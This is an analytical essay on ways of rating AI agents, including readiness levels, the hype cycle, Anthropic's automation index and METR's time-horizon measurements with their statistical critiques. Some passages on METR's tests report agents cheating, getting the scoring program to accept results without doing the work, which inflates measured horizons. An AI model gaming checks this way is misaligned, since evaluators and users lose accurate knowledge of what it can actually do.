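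Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied these levels to AI and added generality as a second dimension, because a technology's level depends on how broadly it is described. For example, a robot that vacuums floors may be at level 9 while one that cleans a whole house is still a laboratory project. For the same reason, "AI agents" have no single readiness level.

Gartner's hype cycle instead tracks people's expectations of a technology, on a curve with five phases. Expectations rise from the "innovation trigger" to the "peak of inflated expectations", fall into the "trough of disillusionment", recover along the "slope of enlightenment" and level off at the "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve and estimate how long it will take to reach the plateau, in ranges such as two to five years.

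Gartner's Japanese branch published two editions in September 2026 with agentic AI at the peak. ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology publisher, reports that agentic AI shared the peak with six other technologies, including self-driving trucks, in the edition on future infrastructure. Gartner also said that agentic AI was still developing and could not yet take over all work, so the realistic approach for now was for people and agents to work together.

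In the other edition, on cloud computing and AI, agentic AI was one of five technologies at the peak, according to ITmedia. "Multi-agent" systems and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, were still on the way up. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, had entered the trough. One product could use all of these techniques and so be in three phases at once, which suggests that the positions describe the reputation of a label more than the state of any system.

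Critics argue that few technologies follow the curve. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had identified early and that then moved through the phases even somewhat predictably. More than 50 appeared in only one year. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert (2016) also found inconsistencies when they looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records. The curve's vertical axis has no unit, so outsiders can't check where a technology belongs.

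Gartner presents the chart mainly as an aid to decisions, meant to show how mature and widespread technologies are and how they relate to business problems. Two of its analysts, Jackie Fenn and Mark Raskino, argued in *Mastering the Hype Cycle* (2008) that the pattern arises because people are drawn to novelty and copy each other's enthusiasm. A manager who knows this is less likely to buy a technology because others are excited about it, or to dismiss it because the first projects failed.

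That is sensible advice even if some technologies don't follow the curve, but forecasting from the curve requires that they do. If agentic AI is at the peak, the curve implies disappointment next and then recovery, but Mullany's count gives little reason to expect either on schedule.

### Share of the work done

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates tasks instead of systems. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and O\*NET is a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Its entries are too broad for following the automation of AI research, so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they arise. It then rated how far current AI automates each one:

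| Level | Part played by AI |
|---|---|
| 0: Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1: Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for instance to look something up |
| 2: Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3: Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4: Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
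| 5: Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic uses these levels, which it calls AL0 to AL5, for its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as an AI that finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person. This seems slightly stricter than Epoch AI's "little or no" human involvement.

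According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks in its internal records of July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a tree of categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then examined how people had carried out the tasks and how much AI had contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

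Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic's have the further problem that an AI is judging the work of AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. Epoch AI also points out that a list based on human work may include tasks AI systems wouldn't need, such as writing a memo to summarise results for colleagues.

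### One coding agent on every scale

The table shows ratings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running one of the company's 2026 models. Most of the ratings are judgements based on the wording of the scales. The hype cycle applies to agentic AI as a whole, and Anthropic's index covers all of the company's use of Claude in AI research and development.

| Scale | Rating | Position |
|---|---|---|
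| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | 2 to 4, depending on settings | Low to high |
| Control ceded (Mitchell and colleagues) | Fully autonomous agent, by the table's wording | Top |
| Levels of AGI, programming only | Probably Expert or higher | High |
| Levels of AGI, all tasks | Emerging or Competent | Low |
| OpenAI's stages | 3, Agents | Middle |
| OECD, language | At least 3 of 5 | Middle or higher |
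| OECD, handling of objects | No ability of its own | Bottom |
| Ritchie and colleagues' hierarchy | At least 3 of 5 | Middle or higher |
| Technology readiness, as a programming tool | 9 of 9 | Top |
| Technology readiness, as a general office worker | Perhaps 6 or 7 of 9 | Middle |
| Hype cycle | Peak of inflated expectations | Second of five phases |
| Automation levels | 4 on about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research work, 5 on none | High, but below the top |

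The first row has a range because users can change the rating without changing how capable the model is. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. A user can agree on a plan with it first, review each change and edit the files alongside it, or can turn off most permission requests.

The Expert rating for programming is less certain than it may look. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. That improvement doesn't place an agent at a percentile of skilled programmers, which would require a comparable group of them to do the same tasks.

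Some outside evidence supports rating Claude below the highest automation level. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR concluded AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to model training.

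A writer could present Claude Code as mature by citing its readiness as a programming tool, or as immature by citing the hype cycle or the general version of *Levels of AGI*, and would be quoting the scales correctly in either case.

### Levels are ranks

Most of these scales rank systems without measuring how far apart they are, so the steps from level 3 to 4 and from level 4 to 5 aren't necessarily the same size. The steps also differ between scales. A developer might move an agent from level 3 to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale by removing a few of the questions it asks the user, while moving up one level on the *Levels of AGI* scale could take years of research. An agent that has climbed one level a year for three years therefore won't necessarily climb another next year.

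Averages of levels are unreliable for the same reason. Suppose company A has half of its tasks at automation level 2 and half at level 5, while company B has all of its tasks at level 4. A averages 3.5 and B averages 4, so B looks more automated. But the numbers only give the order of the levels, which would stay the same if the top level were called 10 instead of 5. A would then average 6 and look more automated than B.

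Reporting the share of tasks at or above a chosen level avoids this problem. AI leads or works autonomously on 50% of A's tasks and 100% of B's, however the levels are numbered. Anthropic reports its index as this kind of share, so readers can compare one month with another. The ranking still depends on the cut-off, because A is ahead if only autonomous work counts.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines levels by how many times an AI multiplies the labour that goes into AI research and development. A "3x AI" triples it, once companies have had a reasonable time, such as six months, to integrate the system and use it widely. The distances between levels are meaningful on this scale, since a 4x AI multiplies labour by twice as much as a 2x AI. The multiplier is hard to measure because doing so requires an estimate of how much the same researchers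 would have achieved without AI.

### Levels in dated forecasts

A forecast can use a level as its threshold if someone other than the forecaster can establish when a system has reached it. Technology readiness levels meet this condition once the forecaster names a task and a place. A checkable forecast for level 9 would be "By the end of 2028, at least ten hospitals will have used an agent to schedule operations in normal service for six months."

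Forecasts can also use Anthropic's index, for example by predicting that at least half of the measured work will be at AL4 or above in the December 2027 figures. The forecaster would have to rely on the company to grade accurately and keep its method the same. The company's policy could also change the result. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and 凤凰网 notes that a slowdown would be expected to change the figures.

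A forecast that uses Feng and colleagues' levels has to specify whether it is about the assisted test or the product's normal settings. If the test has a fixed set of tasks and a pass mark, anyone can repeat the result. A forecast about the product's normal settings is mostly a forecast of what its developer will decide, since a company can add or remove requests for approval in an afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues' scale leaves little to forecast for coding agents, because they already meet the table's description of the top level.

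Forecasters can use the OECD's indicators to predict which level its experts will publish, provided that the experts update their ratings. Predictions based on *Levels of AGI* or OpenAI's stages can't be checked as they stand, because neither scale comes with a test or an independent judge. A forecaster could supply both, but would then be predicting results on the new test, and two people who predicted "Competent AGI by 2028" could have very different tests in mind.

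Readers could also check a forecast that agentic AI will be in the trough of disillusionment in Gartner Japan's 2027 Hype Cycle when the chart comes out. The forecast would be about where Gartner's analysts place agentic AI, so it could prove correct even in a year when agents improved a great deal.

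## Controlled tests of how long a task an agent can finish

Most of the scales described so far rank agents without measuring how far apart they are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents by how long a skilled person needs to do the same work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR published its first chart of these horizons in March 2025, and the chart has probably become the best-known evidence that agents are improving exponentially. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin thinks the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. Much of the disagreement is about how METR converts people's working times into a single number for each agent.

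### From working times to a horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in 2025. In January 2026, METR adopted Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks related to software engineering. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives examples such as writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories). The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours.

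METR first recruits software engineers and times them on the tasks, typically with about four attempts at each. It keeps the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times. If two engineers need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow attempt has less influence than it would on an ordinary average. METR couldn't get valid measurements for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

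METR then gives the agent the same instructions, runs it several times on each task without help, and records each run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

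Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.7. For a one-hour task, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 is 2, so p = 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 80%. For a sixteen-hour task, the difference is −2 and p is about 20%. The agent's 80% time horizon on the same curve is therefore about one hour.

METR's calculation ignores how long the agent takes, so an agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. Such an agent probably solves some four-hour tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted the same task repeatedly, all of its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent and the fitted curve correct.

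The logistic curve is used for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles, notes that the curve doesn't describe how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. The paper also tries a curve on which the success rate decays exponentially with the time a human needs. For the agent in the example, this curve would give a success rate of 84% on one-hour tasks and only 6% on sixteen-hour tasks. On the puzzles, both curves gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of comparable size. But as the example shows, two curves with the same horizon can give considerably different success rates for tasks four times as long as that horizon.

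### From half a minute to sixteen hours

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the best models of their time. Most of the figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The values on the original suite come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
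|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes on the original suite |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours; 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours; 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
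| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Two models have two values because METR changed the test. For Time Horizon 1.1, it added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and switched to different software for running the agents. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out models that developers had withdrawn, very old ones such as GPT-3.5 that would have needed a different scaffold, and models that were far behind the best at release. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, the ranges that allow for chance in the results.

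The measured doubling time changed more. The 2025 paper put it at about seven months. In January 2026 METR estimated 196 days using the whole series from 2019, 131 days using data from 2023 onward, and 89 days using data from 2024 onward. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 18 hours if it doubled every 196 days and about 86 hours if it doubled every 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

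In March 2026 METR corrected its time horizon estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut is small, equal to less than six weeks of progress.

The last model on the chart in this form was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR says on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The result still prompted a weekend of excited posts about whether AI was "taking off", according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

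### Why the latest values are so uncertain

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent solves and some that it fails. If an agent succeeds on nearly everything, the data do little to constrain the fitted curve for long tasks, and a wide range of horizons fits about equally well.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the times for the long ones are more often guesses. David Rein, her colleague at METR, wrote on Twitter that "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

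Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee points out that the uncertainty in these estimates makes it impossible to tell whether the jump was a real acceleration or an accident of which long tasks METR happened to have. Jonas Moss had argued in February 2026 that it isn't possible to distinguish between different growth trajectories using METR's data.

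The estimates could also be too low, since the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above 12 hours than below it. Cotra looked at the task results behind the fitted number. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She concluded that her January predictions were too conservative.

The suite also had few tasks of medium length. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) found only six samples between two and four hours long in the original data, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them, possibly because Anthropic was being cautious about teaching its models to hack. METR's collaborators had published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on contests of the same type. This is not evidence that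 any developer did so, but it shows how much a few tasks of one type could influence the result.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR therefore has to build longer ones.

Cheating is another source of uncertainty, and longer tasks wouldn't remove it. An agent cheats when it gets the scoring program to accept a result without doing the work the task was meant to require, for instance by finding the expected answers. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating. The higher figure counts cheated runs as successes, so it credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures gives the lower figure, which may understate the agent's ability because it might have solved some of those tasks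 honestly if cheating had been impossible.

The two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 25, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Forecasters therefore have to specify how the testers will treat cheating, as well as the task suite, when they predict horizons.

### Tidy tasks and automatic scoring

In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers listed how their tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes much of the list. Programs score the tasks automatically, so each task needs a checkable result, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

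Lee makes a similar point about workplaces, where one task leads into another, the goal may change halfway, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did a job well. An agent could improve quickly on well-defined tasks but slowly on work like this.

METR has tested part of this objection. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR had four developers review 296 AI-written code changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from open-source projects. The developers maintain three of these projects and weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests.

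Reviewers also disagree with one another. The same developers approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, so the researchers adjusted the results to account for this. The adjusted approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Reviewers rejected some changes over style or damage to other code, but many because they hadn't fixed the problem.

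The researchers also converted both results into horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. The agents' approval rate rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test score, though the researchers consider that result statistically weaker.

A human programmer whose work is rejected normally gets comments and revises it, so the 8-minute horizon probably understates what the agent could achieve with a reviewer's help. But the comparison shows that a horizon depends on who or what decides whether the agent succeeded.

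Witkin's claim that the benchmark shows almost nothing seems too harsh. An agent that repeatedly completes a ten-hour programming task without help has a real ability that earlier agents lacked, even if the task was unusually tidy. It is harder to generalize from that result to office work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents company data suggesting that agents manage far shorter tasks in real use.

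### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded to several of these criticisms on 20 November 2026 by publishing a new version of the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on abilities that matter for automating AI research. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

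The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, but they also make METR rely more on estimates of human time, because few people will spend weeks on a task to be timed.

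The open-ended tasks test judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is a fair test of whether an AI could take over research, since researchers have to decide what is worth measuring. It is also hard to train for, because no program can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Developers have used reinforcement learning to improve models at programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically.

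METR had already begun using such tasks in September. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) gave the model five tasks over ten business days. One drew on a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Another, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a measurable result and so is closer to METR's older tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

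Models are improving at judgement too. METR described newer models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". However, METR's staff still found none of the designs useful.

Researchers can't yet calculate a doubling time from these descriptions, because a horizon needs a clear success or failure and a human working time for each task, and expert opinions on research designs include neither. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

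The 3.6-month doubling time and the poor results on judgement are compatible. People who think AI research is mostly work with checkable results will give more weight to the doubling time, while those who think the bottleneck is choosing the right experiment will care more about the evaluations that nobody could use.

### Whose working time

The hours on METR's chart are how long tasks take skilled engineers who are new to the code. An employee who has worked on a program for years may make the same change much faster. Naam writes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast, and that METR understood this.

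If the gap were tenfold for every task, an agent with a METR horizon of ten hours would match only one hour of such an expert's work. The doubling time would be the same, because dividing every horizon by ten leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Agents would reach any given horizon about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) later, or 13 months if each doubling takes four months. That delay matters more for predicting events in 2027 than for choosing between 2030 and 2050.

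Witkin objects that the people themselves are a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. He also says that METR has been less open about this than about how unrealistic its tasks are.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measured how much such problems could matter. METR treats each human time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. AI wrote almost all of the code for this analysis.

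METR also drops people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. When somebody gives up on a task after six hours, that suggests the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Dropping them may therefore have made the tasks look too short and the agents METR tested look less capable than they were, which works against the criticism about expertise.

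The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. He couldn't test one possible bias without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times would be too short for the long tasks and about right for the short ones. A task recorded as eight hours might take a typical engineer twelve. Recent agents would then have longer horizons than the chart shows, while early agents' horizons would be unchanged, so the true doubling time would be shorter.

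Forecasters can therefore rely more on the measured doubling time than on any one agent's horizon, at least as far as errors in the human times are concerned. Cheating and tidy tasks could still distort the doubling time, because they may affect newer agents more than older ones.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. On this assumption, going from a one-minute to a two-minute task is as big a step for an agent as going from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

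They replaced the logarithm of human time with a function f that they estimated from the results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and α is the ability of the AI system. If f were a straight line, this would be METR's curve with one β shared by every system. Alexander Barry had already found, in a March 2026 note for METR, that a shared β predicts results better than a separate one for each system. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend, as long as it never fell as tasks got longer. In a fuller version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length could differ, and allowed for similarities between related tasks.

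The estimated f is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than shorter ones. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They repeatedly fitted the curve on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions of their curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. But for most individual AI systems, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

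The correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis gives no reason to revise the values for agents such as Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

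They also calculated each system's ability, α, directly. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's axis, the results almost matched METR's original horizons, and did so more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of something like general skill at these tasks, even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate.

Their results matter for the new, longer tasks because nobody has shown that difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If difficulty is flat between, say, one week and one month, an agent could pass through that range almost at once, and the chart would show a sharp acceleration. If it rises steeply there, progress would seem to stall. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with every set of horizons so that readers can see such stretches.

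The reanalysis assumes that the tasks are representative and that human time means the same thing for each, so it doesn't address Witkin's criticism. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other fields. METR found only a weak relationship between the two when it applied its method to tasks that involve understanding videos. Matthias Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a wide range of tasks from the labour market.

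### Whether capability has a unit

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, has compared METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that alerted people to climate change. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Keeling Curve and Moore's law describe physical quantities that can be counted, and an extra million molecules or transistors is the same amount in any year. A time horizon, by contrast, is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks are chosen.

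Gregory Lewis argues more generally in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that no scale of capability has equal units. On METR's logarithmic axis, the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen, but on a linear axis it would be an eighth as tall. Agents fall in the same order on both axes, and timing more engineers wouldn't reveal which axis shows equal gains in capability as equal distances.

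One possible answer is to use the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian calculated, though whether the units of that scale are equal depends on the form of the curve they chose. In their model, adding a fixed amount to ability, α, multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. But a statistician could stretch the upper part of the ability scale, change the curve to compensate, and predict the same successes and failures.

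If Lewis is right, the shape of the trend on METR's chart doesn't show whether capability is growing at a constant rate or accelerating. Forecasters can still predict the horizon itself. For example, they can predict whether some agent will have a 50% horizon of 200 hours on a named suite by the end of 2027, and the prediction can be checked if it includes a rule on cheating. But how much more useful that agent would be than one with a 100-hour horizon depends on how much valuable work resembles the suite's tasks and takes a person between 100 and 200 hours.

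## Controlled tests of reliability and of whole jobs

A 50% time horizon is the length of task at which an agent fails half the time, and few people would leave an agent unsupervised on such work. Other tests come closer to measuring what an employer needs to know, either by repeating the same task to see how reliably an agent succeeds or by assigning it a whole piece of professional work.

### Success at least once and success every time

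Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task. Over eight attempts, it has a more than 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.2⁸), but only about a 17% chance of succeeding all eight times (0.8⁸). Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k.

Pass@k suits the programmer from the first section who has good automated tests, if failed attempts do no damage and the programmer is willing to pay for all k attempts. Pass^k suits the refund requests because every attempt reaches a customer.

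Testers estimate pass^k by running the agent at least k times and calculating the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but with so few runs, squaring gives estimates that are too high on average.

An average over many tasks can also hide whether an agent fails unpredictably or always on the same tasks. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, while another always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. Both average 80%, but pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, is 17% for the first agent and 80% for the second. People would have to check everything the first agent did, but they can learn which tasks not to give the second.

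Real agents fall in between. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, cited in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), used METR's data to calculate horizons for four successes out of four and found them 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizons. An agent with a four-hour horizon would therefore have an even chance of four straight successes on tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes.

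Developers have begun to publish such figures themselves. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis on all five attempts, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its success rate on a single attempt must lie between 62.5%, if it got each question either always right or always wrong, and about 91%, if it had the same chance on every question (0.91⁵ is about 62.5%). Comparing the 62.5% with another model's single-attempt score would therefore underrate Astra.

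### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple rule for converting a 50% horizon into a horizon at any other level of reliability. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. This chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive material:

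S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. It works as a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a four-hour horizon has a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour task and about a 71% chance of completing a two-hour task.

The horizon for any success rate p is T × ln p / ln 0.5, where T is the 50% horizon. This is 0.322 T for 80% and about 0.0145 T for 99%. The agent with a four-hour 50% horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 77 minutes but 99% reliable only up to about three and a half minutes.

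We would expect a constant hazard if long tasks were chains of short steps and a failure at any step ruined the whole attempt, as in the earlier example of steps with a 98% chance of success. It would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If the agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the good fit to METR's data as a sign that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

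The rule also implies a delay between when agents can complete a task half the time and when they can complete it reliably. In a 2025 paper, METR estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, so the two seemed to grow at about the same rate. If the horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon is about six and a half months behind the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about two years behind it.

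The table compares the rule's ratio of 0.32 with METR's measurements. The values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for o3 and GPT-5 from tdo. METR tested the first four models on its original suite. The last row uses Time Horizon 1.1 and an analysis that METR (2026) published in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
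| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 0.1 |

A constant hazard fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasonably well, given how noisy the estimates are. For Opus 4.5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Opus 4.6 then improved on both horizons.

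### What the mismatch suggests

There are at least three explanations for ratios as low as Opus 4.5's, and they have different implications for how agents fail.

One view is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, so an agent is most likely to fail early. Ord adopted this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) after seeing an analysis that used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^c). The parameter s sets the time scale, and c sets the direction of the hazard, which is constant if c is 1 and falls if c is below 1. The fitted values of c clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for people.

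With c at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to 27 minutes but still well above it. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's c to be closer to the human value and was puzzled when it wasn't.

Another possibility is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard ones and eight hours on the easy ones. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hazard is constant within each task, but it seems to fall across all the tasks because the agent fails most of the hard ones at short lengths, so its successes on longer tasks come mostly from easy ones.

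Zhao proves that METR's fitted curves can't distinguish a hazard that really falls during a task from one that only appears to fall because tasks differ in difficulty, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If the hazard is constant within tasks, and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, then an agent is as likely to succeed twice at the same one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task. If succeeding twice is more likely, the hazard rises as a task goes on.

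For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, Zhao found that succeeding twice was more likely. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. Merlet Echavarría's result points the same way. A constant hazard would make the horizon for four straight successes four times shorter, but he found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

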